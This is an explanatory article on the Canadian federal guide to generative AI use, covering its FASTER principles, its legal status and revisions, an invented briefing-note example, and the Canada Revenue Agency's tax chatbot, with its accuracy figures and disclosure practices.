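# The Government of Canada's Guide on the Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence

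## What the guide is, how it has changed and its six principles

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat (TBS) publishes the *Guide on the use of generative artificial intelligence* for Canadian federal departments and agencies and their employees. The guide covers software such as ChatGPT, Microsoft Copilot and Midjourney, which produces text, code, images or other content in response to a typed instruction. TBS first published it in September 2023 and issued a second version in February 2024. Its six main principles form the acronym FASTER: Fair, Accountable, Secure, Transparent, Educated and Relevant. The rest of the guide contains advice on privacy, record-keeping, bias, accuracy, legal risk and environmental cost, followed by answers to common employee questions.

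The guide has no legal force of its own, but federal employees must still follow much of it because it includes duties from statutes and mandatory Treasury Board rules.

### Its place among Treasury Board rules

The Treasury Board is a committee of cabinet ministers that oversees federal spending and administration and acts as the employer of the public service. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat (TBS) is the department that supports it. TBS's plan for 2026–27 lists 2,231 full-time equivalent staff and four core responsibilities (spending oversight, administrative leadership, its role as employer, and regulatory oversight). Rules about how other institutions use technology fall under administrative leadership.

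Among those rules, Treasury Board policies and directives are both mandatory. A policy sets out what the heads of institutions must achieve, and a directive gives more detail on how officials must achieve it. The Directive on Automated Decision-Making, in force since 2019, covers systems that make or support decisions about clients. *Responsible AI in the Canadian Federal public service* (Macdonald, 2025), a set of slides by the TBS director for responsible data and AI, calls that directive a "mandatory policy instrument" and describes the generative AI guide as guidance to assist employees and departments.

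Policy implementation notices, which TBS issues to explain how institutions should carry out a policy for a particular tool, are harder to classify because their force seems to vary with their wording. The Government of Canada's *Responsible use of artificial intelligence in government* web page lists the notice on Microsoft Copilot as information for institutions that want to configure and enable the product. The entry for the notice on GCtranslate, a government translation application, is much firmer. It "directs institutions" to adopt the application as their default tool for AI-assisted translation.

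A guide ranks below all of these. In the related *Guide on Departmental AI Responsibilities*, for example, TBS states that the guide "does not alter or replace" the Directive on Service and Digital, which is the binding text on the same subject.

The verbs in the generative AI guide follow this ranking fairly closely. Where TBS writes "must", a law or a mandatory instrument usually imposes the rule. Public servants "must not" put personal information into public tools, because that would be an unlawful disclosure. Institutions "must" meet the requirements of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making when generative AI informs a decision about a client, because the directive already binds them. TBS reserves "should" for its own advice, such as registering for AI tools with a work email address.

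The guide's use of "must" and "should" does not always match what is binding. Its opening paragraph says institutions "must be cautious", although no statute requires caution. In the frequently asked questions, TBS writes that anyone considering these tools for administrative decisions "should comply" with the directive's documentation requirements, which are compulsory wherever the directive applies. The lists of "best practices" also mix requirements with advice. An instruction to comply with the directive appears in the same list as a suggestion to keep up with developments in AI regulation. Readers therefore have to look for the law or directive behind a given line to know whether it is binding.

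Ignoring a "should" in the guide does not in itself break a Treasury Board rule, but an employee's own institution may have stricter rules, since TBS advises each institution to write guidance suited to its work.

### Generative AI and the security categories

TBS uses the definition of AI in the Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which is information technology that performs tasks that would ordinarily require "biological brainpower". Generative AI is AI that produces content. A user types a prompt, usually a short instruction, and the model produces output that is statistically likely given its training data, for example by repeatedly predicting the next word. The output can look like a person's work and still be wrong. It also reflects the limits of the training data, which may be out of date or biased, or may include less French than English, a practical problem for a government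 that works in both languages.

Whether an employee may give information to such a tool depends first on the information's security category. Canadian government information is protected if its disclosure could injure a person, a business or some other interest outside the national interest. The levels range from Protected A (limited injury) to Protected C (extremely grave injury), and a medical file would typically be Protected B. Information is classified if its disclosure could injure the national interest, and the levels are Confidential, Secret and Top Secret. All other information is unclassified.

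The information's category determines which systems may hold it. The Government of Canada's *Generative Artificial Intelligence (AI) in your daily work* (2024), a one-page summary of the guide for employees, limits public tools to unclassified data. Public tools are online services that are open to anyone and not managed by the government. Protected material needs a government-managed tool with controls suited to its level. TBS also advises against sending outside tools anything, even an unclassified query, that could undermine public trust if it became public.

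### Two versions and some unnumbered edits

The PDF of the first version, TBS's *Guide on the use of Generative AI* (2023), is dated 4 September 2023. The guide became public on 6 September, the day Catherine Luelo, then Chief Information Officer of Canada, sent it to the chief information, data and security officers of federal departments. In *Guide on the use of generative artificial intelligence (AI)*, Luelo (2023) called it "preliminary guidance" and asked organizations to take a cautious approach, but said they should explore the tools. ChatGPT had then been available for about nine months. Global Government Forum's *Canadian public servants issued guidelines for using generative AI* reported that Anita Anand, then the minister in charge of the Treasury Board, linked the guide to "the initial stages" of the public service's recognition of AI.

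The official timeline in TBS's *Responsible use of artificial intelligence (AI)* dates the second version to 20 February 2024. A PDF dated 12 February 2024, TBS's *Guide on the use of generative AI* (2024), looks like a new edition because it has its own catalogue number, but it contains the old text, including the phrase "preliminary guidance" and the 2023 wording of the six principles. Before the revision, TBS heard from academics, industry and bargaining agents (the unions that represent public servants). The timeline lists fuller definitions of the FASTER principles, new sections on the responsibilities of institutions and on documentation, and more answers to common questions.

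In October 2025 Macdonald noted a "2025 update ongoing", but no version labelled as the third had appeared by early December 2026. The guide's web page, which TBS modified on 12 August 2026, still contains the phrase "this second version". Its example of a model with outdated training data is still ChatGPT-3.5, whose data ended in early 2022. That model was several generations old by August 2026.

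The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat has edited the guide without changing its version number. One of the best practices refers institutions to *Deploying AI Systems Securely*, which the US National Security Agency released in April 2024, two months after the guide's second version. Such edits may explain why the Universidad de los Andes' page on the guide, part of a Colombian database of public-sector instruments, lists four updates. Differences between the 2023 text and the current one therefore do not necessarily date from February 2024.

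The government has meanwhile covered new subjects in separate documents. The most important is its *Guide on the Use of Agentic Artificial Intelligence*, which covers AI systems that take actions in other systems as well as produce content. It goes further on governance than the generative AI guide but keeps the six FASTER principles that TBS introduced there.

### The six FASTER principles

TBS has expanded five of the six definitions since 2023 and left Educated unchanged. Most of the additions concern institutions that deploy a tool, whereas the original definitions read mainly as advice to people writing prompts.

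Fair means that generated content neither contains nor amplifies bias, and that it meets obligations on human rights, accessibility, and procedural and substantive fairness. For employees, this means checking outputs for stereotypes and wording prompts neutrally. TBS advises institutions deploying a tool to start at the design stage with gender-based analysis plus, the federal method for assessing how a measure affects different groups of people, and to test the data, model and outputs for bias before and after launch. Most of this was already in the 2023 text. The current definition adds engagement with affected stakeholders before deployment, and the accompanying advice extends that engagement to the clients the tool would affect. TBS now also advises that an institution should not deploy a tool if it cannot manage the risk of biased outputs.

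In 2023, accountability meant taking responsibility for the content that tools generated, which had to be factual, legal, ethical and within the supplier's terms of use. TBS has since widened this to "the impacts of their use". The change matters because a summary can be accurate in every sentence and still mislead an officer who relies on it for something it leaves out. TBS expects employees to check generated content against trusted sources, or have a knowledgeable colleague check it, and to drop it if neither is possible. It has also added monitoring and oversight for institutions. It wants them to track a tool's performance, document problems, and pause deployment when the tool falls short of its targets.

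Under the Secure principle, the tool and its infrastructure have to suit the security category of the information entered. Employees should also find out whether a supplier uses their prompts for training, and opt out where they can. The detailed advice has changed more than the principle's definition. In 2023 TBS told people to "consult" the departmental chief security officer before using generative AI for protected or other sensitive information. The current text calls for that officer's approval. In 2023 TBS advised institutions to test whether a system met key performance targets, and it now wants them to look for harmful effects and malicious use as well. For systems open to the public, it recommends penetration testing, adversarial testing or red teaming, in which testers deliberately attack a system to find its weaknesses. Institutions should also have a plan for responding to cyber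 security incidents.

Under the "Transparent" principle, employees label AI-generated content and institutions tell people when they are dealing with a machine. If a tool supports a decision, the institution also has to document the decision and be able to explain it. These simpler measures were already in the guide in 2023. A more difficult one has since been added, that institutions deploying a tool should provide information on their policies, appropriate use, the training data and the model. TBS concedes elsewhere in the guide that training data is hard to access and assess, partly because many of the tools are proprietary. A department that builds on a commercial model can only pass on what the supplier discloses, which may be very little for training data.

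The "Educated" principle covers learning what the tools do well and badly, how to write prompts, and how to spot weak outputs. Its definition is addressed to users and has not changed, but under the newer section on institutional responsibilities, employers are to make sure that employees can access and take training. The Canada School of Public Service, the government's training body, offers a course called Using Generative AI in the Government of Canada. TBS is partly worried about automation bias, the tendency to favour a machine's answer even when other evidence contradicts it. It advises employees to form their own view before they ask the tool for one, and to avoid relying on the tool for skills they do not have themselves. Someone who has never learned to read a budget table, for example, would struggle to notice that a chatbot had misread one.

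"Relevant" is the principle that allows for not using AI at all. A tool should meet a need of the user or the organization, and TBS observes that AI tools "aren't the best choice in every situation". The current definition adds environmental impact as a factor in choosing a tool. The advice to institutions is fairly concrete. They should include an environmental impact assessment in the proposal to buy or build a tool, ask the supplier about emissions targets, and comply with the Policy on Green Procurement. The advice to individual users, to choose tools hosted in net-zero or carbon-neutral data centres, is much less practical, since few employees would know where their prompts are processed. A smaller change is that the aim, which in 2023 was improved outcomes "for Canadians", is now better outcomes "for clients". TBS gives no reason for this change, but "clients" is more accurate, since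 many people who apply to federal institutions, especially immigration applicants, are not Canadian citizens.

### Low-risk uses first

The principles apply to every use, but TBS does not expect the same effort each time. It assesses risk by what a tool is for and what safeguards are in place, and recommends that institutions experiment with low-risk uses before they consider higher-risk ones. Its examples of low-risk uses are writing an email that invites colleagues to a team-building event and editing a draft that will go through further review and approval. It considers deploying a chatbot for the public and summarizing client information higher-risk.

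Summarizing is a common use of language models, and TBS lists it among the tasks that these tools can support. The risk is higher in the last example because the text is about a client, and an officer may later use the summary in deciding that client's case. The risk is lower in the editing example because other people will read the draft before it is used.

The recommended approach in 2023 did not include these examples. TBS told institutions only to restrict the tools to activities where they could manage the risks. The four examples are a clear improvement, but the guide has no assessment method equivalent to the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, the scored questionnaire that the directive requires, so an institution has to use its judgment when a case falls somewhere in the middle.

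The guide's frequently asked questions give a little guidance on specific uses. Employees may use generative AI for programming if they consider the security category of the code and the risk of breaching open-source licences. For web posts and social media, the answer is "Use caution". In policy work, employees may brainstorm with a chatbot but may not use it to recommend, make or interpret policy.

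In both versions, TBS also advises institutions to evaluate the tools for their potential to help employees, "not replace them". The newer version adds that managers should keep realistic expectations of productivity gains and that institutions should consult bargaining agents before high-risk deployments. This advice covers how to choose and introduce software, and does not protect anyone from losing a job.

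### Who is responsible for the guide now

The guide came from the Responsible Data and AI team in TBS's Office of the Chief Information Officer. Luelo directed questions to the team in 2023, and Macdonald, the team's director, gave the same contact address in October 2025.

The government has since reorganized its digital work. On 3 September 2026 Prime Minister Mark Carney launched Digital Transformation Canada, a federal organization led by Patrick Pichette, a former chief financial officer of Google. According to the Prime Minister of Canada's *Prime Minister Carney launches Digital Transformation Canada* (2026), its purpose is to make federal services easier to use through digital technology. It reports to Joël Lightbound, the Minister of Government Transformation, Public Works and Procurement, and brings together Shared Services Canada, which runs much of the government's information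 technology, the Canadian Digital Service, and "selected functions" from TBS and the procurement department.

The announcement does not name the TBS functions. *Ottawa taps Patrick Pichette to lead new digital transformation agency* (Hemmadi, 2026) suggests they are operational, since the new body absorbs teams that ran applications and virtual services and is to roll out a shared AI and digital toolkit across the public service. In *Implementing AI in Government*, a commentator with the newsletter Governance Matters (2026) interprets the change more broadly, as putting the core digital functions, "policy and money", in one place. If that is right, the guide could move too, but the commentator does not mention it, and the Government of Canada page that leads to the AI guidance, modified a month after the launch, names no new owner.

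On the public record, TBS is still responsible for the guide, but that could change. The government plans a Digital Transformation Canada Act, and that organization is still filling its senior posts. On 3 December 2026 it recruited Diederik van Liere from the financial company Wealthsimple for a role similar to his old one as chief technology officer, according to The Canadian Press' *Ottawa taps Wealthsimple's chief tech officer to streamline government services* (2026). A transfer would matter because the people charged with speeding up the adoption of AI would then also write the advice on when to hold back from using it.

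Pringle (2026), in *Feds to spend $1 billion on digital transformation of public service*, reported that the federal budget of November 2026 provides $1 billion (in Canadian dollars) over five years for a Government Transformation Fund to accelerate large information technology projects. Pringle reported a further $17.6 million for fellowships for outside experts, while Osborne (2026), in *Did the budget forget the internet… again?*, gives $21.8 million for the fellowship program. Osborne adds that the government has not yet explained which projects the $1 billion will pay for.

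The same budget keeps the government on course to shrink the public service by 10 per cent by 2029. Pringle reports both the AI spending and the cuts without attributing one to the other. Even so, employees will read the guide's assurance that these tools are there to help them, not replace them, while the government plans to reduce its workforce.

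## A public servant drafts a briefing note with a chatbot

In this invented example, an analyst in a federal department has one afternoon to prepare her director for a meeting with an industry association about a grant program. She has three documents. The first is the association's published report on delays in the program. The second is a colleague's internal memo, which is Protected A because it contains one company's confidential finances. The third is a letter from an applicant complaining that he missed a deadline because he was ill, which is Protected B because it gives his name and diagnosis. She wants a chatbot to turn the three into a briefing note of a page and a half.

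TBS allows employees to draft briefing notes with generative AI, "depending on the context", and the guide's scenarios include a summary for a director. The tool determines which documents the analyst may use and whose approval she needs. Her duties to check the draft, tell people she used a chatbot and keep records are nearly the same for every tool.

### With a public tool

She may paste the association's report into the free version of ChatGPT, but not the memo or the letter. TBS does not ask for special approval when an employee uses a public tool for unclassified material. She should register with her work email address, opt out of training on her prompts, choose a password different from those she uses on work devices, and turn on two-factor authentication where she can. The guide's one-page summary, *Generative AI in your daily work*, also suggests setting the tool so that it does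 not save conversations.

None of these settings makes it acceptable to paste in the letter, because the ban on personal information in public tools has no exception for careful users. Deleting the applicant's name might not be enough, because personal information is information about an "identifiable individual", and a rare diagnosis together with the name of a small town could identify him. The analyst's own instructions can also be a problem, even when they contain nothing protected. For example, a request to list the points in the report that might embarrass the minister could undermine public trust if it came out.

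The rule on personal information used to depend on a contract. In the 2023 version, TBS wrote that employees should not enter personal information into a generative AI tool unless a contract governed how the supplier would use and protect it. But TBS also told them not to enter it into any tool the government did not manage. A department with a contract for a commercial chatbot could therefore have read the privacy section as permitting something that the list of best practices prohibited.

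In the current text, the test is whether the government controls the tool. TBS treats entering personal information into a public tool as an unlawful disclosure because the supplier might store a copy. Employees may enter it into systems that the government controls or configures, once appropriate privacy and security controls are in place. The current "must not" is firmer than the "should not" of 2023. The test is also easier to apply, since few analysts see a supplier's contract but most can tell whether they are using a government system. TBS still wants legal services, the chief security officer and the privacy team to review a supplier's terms before anyone uses a system for sensitive information.

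### With Microsoft Copilot's browser chat

Copilot's browser chat looks like a government tool because it comes with the Microsoft licence that Shared Services Canada buys, and the analyst signs in with her government account. If she relied only on the guide, she could reasonably conclude that the government has "configured" it and that she can enter the letter.

Copilot would not let her use any more of her documents than ChatGPT would. A separate notice, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Microsoft Copilot for Work (Web Browser Chat Based Application) Policy Implementation Notice* (2025), took effect on 1 February 2025 and limits the application to unclassified information.

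Most of the notice is for the people who manage a department's computers. Departments may choose whether to offer the application, but one that offers it must first activate Microsoft's Enterprise Data Protection setting in its Microsoft 365 environment, enable Copilot in the sidebar of the Edge browser, and restrict sign-in to Government of Canada identities. It should then tell employees that the application is available, help them use it properly, and encourage them to follow the guide.

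TBS adds that it may audit which institutions enable Copilot. Such an audit would not show that an analyst had pasted in someone's diagnosis, and the notice contains no procedure for finding out what employees type. The notice also covers only the browser chat, so it does not settle what she may enter into other Microsoft products with the Copilot name.

### With a tool approved for protected information

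Now suppose the analyst's department runs its own chatbot, which it has approved for information up to Protected B. She may use the report, the memo and the letter with it. This chatbot is also invented, but some departments do have internal ones. Shared Services Canada was piloting CANChat in 2025 for tasks such as drafting, summarizing and preparing for meetings, according to The Hill Times' *From chatbots to translation*.

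This is the first of the analyst's material that requires the chief security officer's approval, and TBS recommends a formal risk assessment as part of that approval. Before buying or building the tool, the department also had to consult its privacy officials on whether it needed a Privacy Impact Assessment, a review that identifies and reduces privacy risks.

TBS does not say whether each analyst has to ask the security officer. Its answer on briefing notes suggests not, since TBS asks employees there only to confirm that the tool suits the information's security category. The sensible reading is that the officer approves the tool once, and the analyst then checks that the approval covers Protected B.

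She should still think about what the director needs. A director about to meet an industry association probably needs to know that the deadline causes hardship, but not who fell ill. A summary that mentions the applicant's illness could count as new personal information, which she would have to verify and protect as she protects the letter. In 2023 TBS warned that passing such information to a different program for an unrelated benefit may be a privacy breach.

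The director may also want the note in French. The government has a translation tool, GCtranslate, which launched in September 2025 according to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Question Period Note* (2026). The Secretariat's *Policy Implementation Notice for Departmental Adoption of GCtranslate*, on a page dated May 2026, makes it the default AI tool for routine internal translation of information up to Protected B. The analyst could therefore translate the memo with GCtranslate even in a department where the only chatbot is Copilot.

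If the note is for a minister or the public, a professional translator must review the translation. For other texts, TBS strongly recommends a review to make sure the English and French are of equal quality.

TBS follows up on GCtranslate much more closely than on Copilot. Departments must confirm within 90 days of receiving the application that they have put it into use. A chief information officer who cannot comply, for a reason such as an existing contract, must inform TBS within the same period. TBS will reassess the requirement within two years. The notice does not forbid other translation tools for unclassified text. Its stated purpose is to direct institutions, but its operative sentence uses "should".

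### Checking the draft

Whichever chatbot she uses, the analyst is responsible for ensuring that the note is accurate, non-partisan and unbiased and respects intellectual property law. However, TBS also writes, "Don't use generative AI when factual accuracy or data integrity is needed." Taken literally, this rules out briefing notes, because a director needs accurate facts, and most of the other uses that TBS permits, including summaries, translation and computer code.

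The surrounding advice supports a narrower reading of that line, since TBS expects employees to check generated content and drop what they cannot confirm. The one-page summary rules out using AI for fact-checking or as the only source of information for an important business decision. On this reading, the analyst may use a chatbot if she will verify the facts herself, but not if she would treat its answer as final. The guide would be clearer if TBS replaced that line with this rule.

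Even the narrower rule takes some work to follow. Suppose the chatbot writes that the department processes applications in 40 days, when the association's report gave 40 days as the target. The analyst will catch this if she compares each figure with the source. Omissions are harder to catch. If the chatbot leaves out the association's plan to take the department to court, nothing in the summary will look wrong. She will notice only if she has read the report, in which case the chatbot has only saved her some writing.

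Research carries a similar risk, because a chatbot can invent a source. The Government of Canada lists initial research and finding sources among the permitted uses, but TBS advises against using a chatbot as a search engine unless it provides sources that the employee can check.

To check for copyright problems, TBS suggests searching the internet and comparing the output with published material. If a passage is identical or substantially similar to a protected work, the analyst should attribute it properly or remove it. TBS expects people to be "extremely vigilant" about anything they will publish, and considers the risk lower when the tool edits text the employee wrote. The analyst's note is internal, but it summarizes someone else's report, so that report is the first thing to compare it with. A web search is good at finding copied sentences but much worse at finding close paraphrases,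 which could also be "substantially similar".

The limits on policy work affect the end of the note more than the beginning, because briefing notes often close with a recommendation, which the analyst has to work out herself. She could use the chatbot to brainstorm responses to the association's complaints, but she has to rank them herself. She could not ask it whether the program's rules permit an extension for illness, because answering would mean interpreting policy. Once she has written her recommendation, she could presumably have the chatbot tidy the prose, since TBS permits editing. She has to validate anything from the brainstorming before using it as evidence.

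### Telling people about the chatbot

TBS sets out the duty to disclose in several places, and the wording differs. An employee who drafts a briefing note has to inform management that she used a generative AI tool. TBS also tells employees more generally to inform their manager whenever they use generative AI at work, with no exception for small uses. In the answer on record-keeping, TBS asks employees to notify the manager of "any substantive use". For web posts and other public communications, they must inform the public of "any significant use", and the advice on policy development contains the same phrase. In its one-page summary, the Government of Canada tells employees to indicate on the final product that they used generative AI and to let their manager know, with no minimum level of use.

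These rules set at least three thresholds (any use, substantive use and significant use), and TBS defines neither "substantive" nor "significant". If the analyst writes the note herself and asks Copilot only to shorten two sentences, the one-page summary would have her mark the note and tell her manager, but under the answer on record-keeping she could reasonably do neither. Putting the same short line on every note is safe and takes almost no effort, but then the director cannot tell which notes a chatbot largely wrote. TBS suggests considering how much generated content is in the final product, but only as a factor in deciding what to disclose.

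It is also not entirely clear what the line should include. TBS says it should at least name the system and its version. Yet in its own scenario of a summary for a director, TBS suggests a note at the bottom of the email that names the tool, but not the version, and confirms that the employee reviewed the content for accuracy. The one-page summary itself ends with a line disclosing that it was edited with Copilot, again without the version.

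A real disclosure appeared in July 2025 in the *Annual Report to the Prime Minister on the Public Service of Canada* (2025) from the Privy Council Office, the department that supports the prime minister and cabinet. The Hill Times reported that, according to a disclaimer, staff wrote the section on AI with the help of "a generative AI tool approved for use" by public servants. They used the tool for plain language and brainstorming, and people reviewed and edited the output. As The Hill Times quoted it, the disclaimer includes the purpose and the human review, both of which TBS treats as optional, but omits the system's name and version, which TBS treats as the minimum. Most readers would probably find the purpose and the review more useful.

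TBS may since have settled some of this. The Government of Canada writes on its responsible AI use web page, modified on 2 October 2026, that its guidance on generative AI covers how to "disclose AI use". That could refer to a newer document or to the answers in the guide, and the page gives no threshold. The Government of Canada's *AI Strategy for the Federal Public Service 2025-2027* makes a broad promise to inform clients and public servants "when and how we use AI", which does not settle the matter either.

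### Keeping records

Whether the analyst must keep a record depends on whether the information has business value, not on whether she has told her manager. Under the Directive on Service and Digital, employees must document their activities and decisions "of business value", roughly those that the department may later need to explain or rely on. Information that is useful only for a short time is transitory. TBS considers drafting, brainstorming and translation more likely to produce transitory information, so the analyst will not normally need to document her prompts and rough drafts.

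If the director relies on the finished note when she offers the association a change to the program, the note becomes part of the record of that decision, as it would if the analyst had typed every word. TBS's examples of what to document include a department's decision to deploy a chatbot and the steps it takes to make sure the output is accurate. The guide does not make clear whether those steps include something as small as an analyst's check of a single summary.

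This test is a little hard to reconcile with the tip to turn off saved conversations. An analyst who follows that tip has to copy anything worth keeping into the department's files before she closes the chat. She should also assume that someone outside the department could ask to see what remains, because TBS applies the Access to Information Act to all documentation about the use of generative AI systems under a department's control.

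### What public servants do in practice

Statistics Canada's *Workplace artificial intelligence use* (2026) provides the best official figure for generative AI use in the public sector. In survey data from September 2024 to July 2025, about 25 per cent of public sector employees had used generative AI in their main job in the previous 12 months, compared with 22 per cent of all workers. The public sector figure is an average over the survey period, during which use among all workers rose from 17 to 30 per cent, so it was probably out of date by the time Statistics Canada published it in June 2026. It also does not separate federal employees from other public sector workers, or show how often people used the tools or which ones they chose.

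KPMG in Canada, a consultancy, surveyed 349 federal, provincial and municipal employees online in July and August 2025 and asked which AI tools they used. Of these, 48 per cent used AI tools for work. Half of those users relied only on public tools, a third only on tools from their employer, and 17 per cent on both, so about two thirds used public tools at least some of the time. The AI users' main tasks were much like the analyst's: summarizing information, drafting and editing documents, preliminary research and brainstorming.

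These percentages are not reliable estimates for the federal public service. Only 41 per cent of the respondents (roughly 143 people) worked for the federal government, and KPMG did not publish their answers separately. The survey targeted leaders and senior professionals, whom KPMG recruited from a commercial panel and its own public sector clients. Seniority may explain part of the gap with the official figure, since Statistics Canada also found above-average use among managers. KPMG also has a commercial interest because it advises organizations on AI and data governance, and it presented the results as a reason for governments to adopt formal AI policies faster.

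Using a public tool does not in itself break the federal rules, since employees may enter unclassified material. Neither survey reports what people paste in, so they can't show how many users break the rules. They also don't report how many tell their managers. KPMG's figures on training are more worrying for TBS, which relies on employees to judge what they may enter and whether the output is right. Sixty per cent of respondents said their employer did not provide data literacy training.

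The evidence most specific to the federal government is indirect. A spokesperson for the Translation Bureau, the government's translation service, told The Hill Times that the bureau noticed in 2025 that requests had declined and took this as a sign that employees were using outside services such as Google Translate and DeepL. The bureau had not counted users, and requests could have fallen for other reasons. But it was concerned enough to launch a prototype called PSPC Translate as a secure alternative, a few months before GCtranslate appeared. Nathan Prier, president of the Canadian Association of Professional Employees, a large public service union, objected that "critical nuances are lost" when machines translate instead of people.

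## A department puts a chatbot or an AI agent into service

In March 2025, during tax season, the Canada Revenue Agency launched a beta (test) version of a chatbot that answers taxpayers' questions with generative AI. A spokesperson told The Hill Times that the agency had built it in-house after starting to experiment with AI in 2023. The agency's older chatbot, Charlie, answered from scripts written in advance, according to Barrie 360, an Ontario news site. In November 2025 the agency upgraded Charlie to generative AI as well. It now calls its chatbot a "virtual assistant" and has dropped the beta label.

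The Canada Revenue Agency's chatbot is a useful test of the guide because little else compels the agency to follow the guide's advice. The Directive on Automated Decision-Making covers decisions about clients, but the chatbot gives general information and cannot answer questions about anyone's tax account. TBS still treats a public chatbot as a higher-risk use and gives institutions that deploy one a longer list of advice. Outsiders can compare that list only with what the agency has published, so they may miss work that it never made public.

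### Consultation and privacy

TBS wants institutions to involve lawyers, privacy and security experts, its own Office of the Chief Information Officer, unions and clients before they offer a tool to the public. The best evidence of consultation is the Union of Taxation Employees' *Minutes of the Technological Change Sub-Committee Meeting* (2025). On 6 February 2025, about a month before the launch, managers told the union that two internal pilots had shown that generative AI was feasible and beneficial for the chatbot, despite some risks. The union worried about the protection of personal information and about employees being held more accountable as AI spread. Managers replied that the chatbot would use only public web pages, and suggested talking again at the next meeting.

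By then the agency already planned to launch for the 2025 filing season, so this looks more like a briefing than a consultation, although there may have been earlier talks. The agency seems to have involved clients even later, since it intended to collect their feedback from the beta. TBS advises consulting them at the design stage.

The agency had to ask its privacy officials whether the chatbot needed a Privacy Impact Assessment. None of the published assessments listed on the Canada Revenue Agency's *Privacy assessments* page has the chatbot in its title. One of them, *Assessment, Benefit and Service Branch (ABSB) Contact Centre Operations v3.0*, could cover it, since the same branch presented the chatbot to the union. Or the officials may have decided that a tool built on public web pages did not need an assessment.

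That decision would be easier to defend if the agency were clearer about what chat data it keeps. The Canada Revenue Agency's *CRA's online chat services* page tells users not to enter personal information and says their chat history is "not stored or used", but the next sentence says their questions are "temporarily retained" to improve their experience. In December 2025, the agency told Parliament that it could not count the chatbot's correct answers without reviewing "all interaction transcripts", which implies that it had transcripts.

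In the agency's online accounts, the chatbot can also transfer a user to an employee and give the employee a summary of the conversation. If a taxpayer has mentioned a divorce or a disability despite the warning, that summary could count as new personal information, which the agency would have to protect.

### Bias, French and deliberate attacks

TBS advises departments to study a chatbot's effects on different groups of people before and after launch, but the agency's chat page reports no such study. The page asks users to write complete sentences and avoid slang, so people who write English or French poorly may get worse answers, even to questions about filing deadlines. Some of them are newcomers who most need help with a first tax return. Such gaps are common. Joanna Redden of Western University compiled a database of more than 300 federal uses of AI, and The Hill Times reported that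 only four per cent had a public assessment of how their effects vary with race, sex or other characteristics protected by law.

Quality in English and French is easier to measure, and TBS expects institutions to test both before deployment. The Canada Revenue Agency has not published separate results for the two languages on its chat page or in its report on the 2026 tax season. The Canadian Digital Service (2025) has done so for a similar tool, AI Answers, which uses government websites to answer questions about government services. Experts checked the answers to 800 questions from a trial and found them accurate 95 per cent of the time in English and 94 per cent in French. About a fifth of the questions in the trial concerned the Canada Revenue Agency's services.

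The chat page also does not mention adversarial testing or the independent audits that TBS recommends. Publishing any weaknesses found would help attackers, but the agency could still say whether anyone has looked for them.

### Sources, warnings and a human alternative

The agency has followed the advice on grounding more visibly. Grounding means giving a model chosen documents and instructing it to answer from them, so that it relies less on what it learned in training. The chatbot uses content from Canada.ca, the government's main website. The Canada Revenue Agency's *Standing Committee on Public Accounts (PACP)* (2025), a set of briefing notes for a parliamentary hearing, describes a plan to expand this content from 6,000 web pages to more than 18,000 in November 2025.

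For *The CRA spent $18M on 'Charlie,' a new tax information chatbot* (Nardi, 2025), a reporter asked the chatbot why it had cost $18 million. It replied that "the context provided" did not include that information and suggested contacting the agency. A grounded chatbot should respond this way when its documents contain no answer. It can still choose the wrong page or misread the right one, however, and a larger collection gives it more pages to confuse. This is one reason TBS also advises linking answers to authoritative sources, so that users can check them.

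TBS suggests starting a chat with a note that tells clients they are not talking to a person, explains how to use the tool and what answers to expect, and asks them not to enter personal information. The agency's chat page covers all of this. It also warns that answers may not be fully accurate and are not professional tax or legal advice, and it tells people to use them "at your own risk". TBS also wants institutions to publish which model they use, what they have done to reduce the risks, how the model's developers built it and where the training data came from, but the agency's page does not name the model.

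The phrase "at your own risk" is hard to reconcile with the guide's principle that institutions take responsibility for what their tools generate. TBS suggests a disclaimer to limit liability, but it also warns that the government could be liable for harm from a chatbot's misinformation. A taxpayer who follows a wrong answer may have to pay a penalty. The agency can cancel penalties and interest that result from incorrect information it provided, and it decides case by case. Its briefing notes discuss this for telephone staff and do not say whether a chatbot's answer would count. If the agency really does not store chats, the taxpayer would also need a copy of the conversation to prove what the chatbot's answer was.

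People who want a non-automated alternative can chat online with a Canada Revenue Agency employee on weekdays from 8 a.m. to 8 p.m. Eastern time, but they must sign in and start with the chatbot. The online chat does not cover capital gains, rental income, business income or several other complicated subjects, for which people have to phone. In 2024–25 only 18 per cent of callers reached someone within 15 minutes, according to the Office of the Auditor General of Canada's *Canada Revenue Agency Contact Centres*. The agency has since improved access, answering more than 75 per cent of individual callers on average in the 2026 tax season, according to its *Canadians experience improved service delivery and responsiveness from the CRA* (2026).

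### How often the chatbot is right

The best-known accuracy figure is for the old chatbot. In an October 2025 report, Auditor General Karen Hogan found that Charlie had answered only two of six questions correctly, while other public AI tools answered five. According to openparliament.ca's *Evidence of meeting #10 for Public Accounts in the 45th Parliament*, Hogan told a parliamentary committee that Charlie did poorly on questions about business taxes because it contained only general information on personal income tax. Nardi's headline applies the result to a "new" chatbot that is "wrong most of the time", but the article explains that the agency upgraded Charlie after the audit. Six questions are also too few to judge either version.

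The only measured accuracy figure for the generative version comes from the agency itself. Nardi reported that testing before release suggested an accuracy of "approximately 90%". The agency did not say in the published answer which questions it used or how it marked them. The chatbot took more than 657,000 questions in about ten weeks during the 2026 tax season. If that rate held, roughly 66,000 of the answers were wrong.

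The agency's explanation for having no figure from live use is weak, because it could check a random sample of transcripts instead of reviewing every one. With a sample of 800 answers, the same number the Canadian Digital Service had experts check, it could estimate a rate near 90 per cent to within about two percentage points.

Staff are not necessarily more accurate than the chatbot. The Office of the Auditor General of Canada made 167 test calls with general questions, and staff answered correctly 17 per cent of the time on individual taxes and 54 per cent on business taxes. The agency reports 94 per cent accuracy in its own reviews of calls, most of which concern a specific taxpayer's file. These tests used different questions and graders, so they don't show whether the chatbot or the staff are more accurate. They suggest that someone with a general question should check the answer on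 the website even after speaking to a person.

Outsiders cannot check whether the agency follows the guide's advice to pause a tool that misses its performance targets. The agency mentioned a 70 per cent "accuracy threshold" for its chatbot, Charlie, in an earlier period, but has published no target for the generative version on its chat page.

### The environmental cost

The guide's environmental advice also depends on information from suppliers. TBS advises institutions on green procurement and tells them to prefer developers that report their emissions under the GHG Protocol, a widely used accounting standard. It also tells them to estimate a system's carbon footprint before training or deploying it, and to consider electricity, water use and the manufacture of hardware. The agency's chat page and its report on the tax season give no environmental figures. They also do not name the model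 or the data centre, so an outsider could not make even a rough estimate.

### When other documents cite the guide

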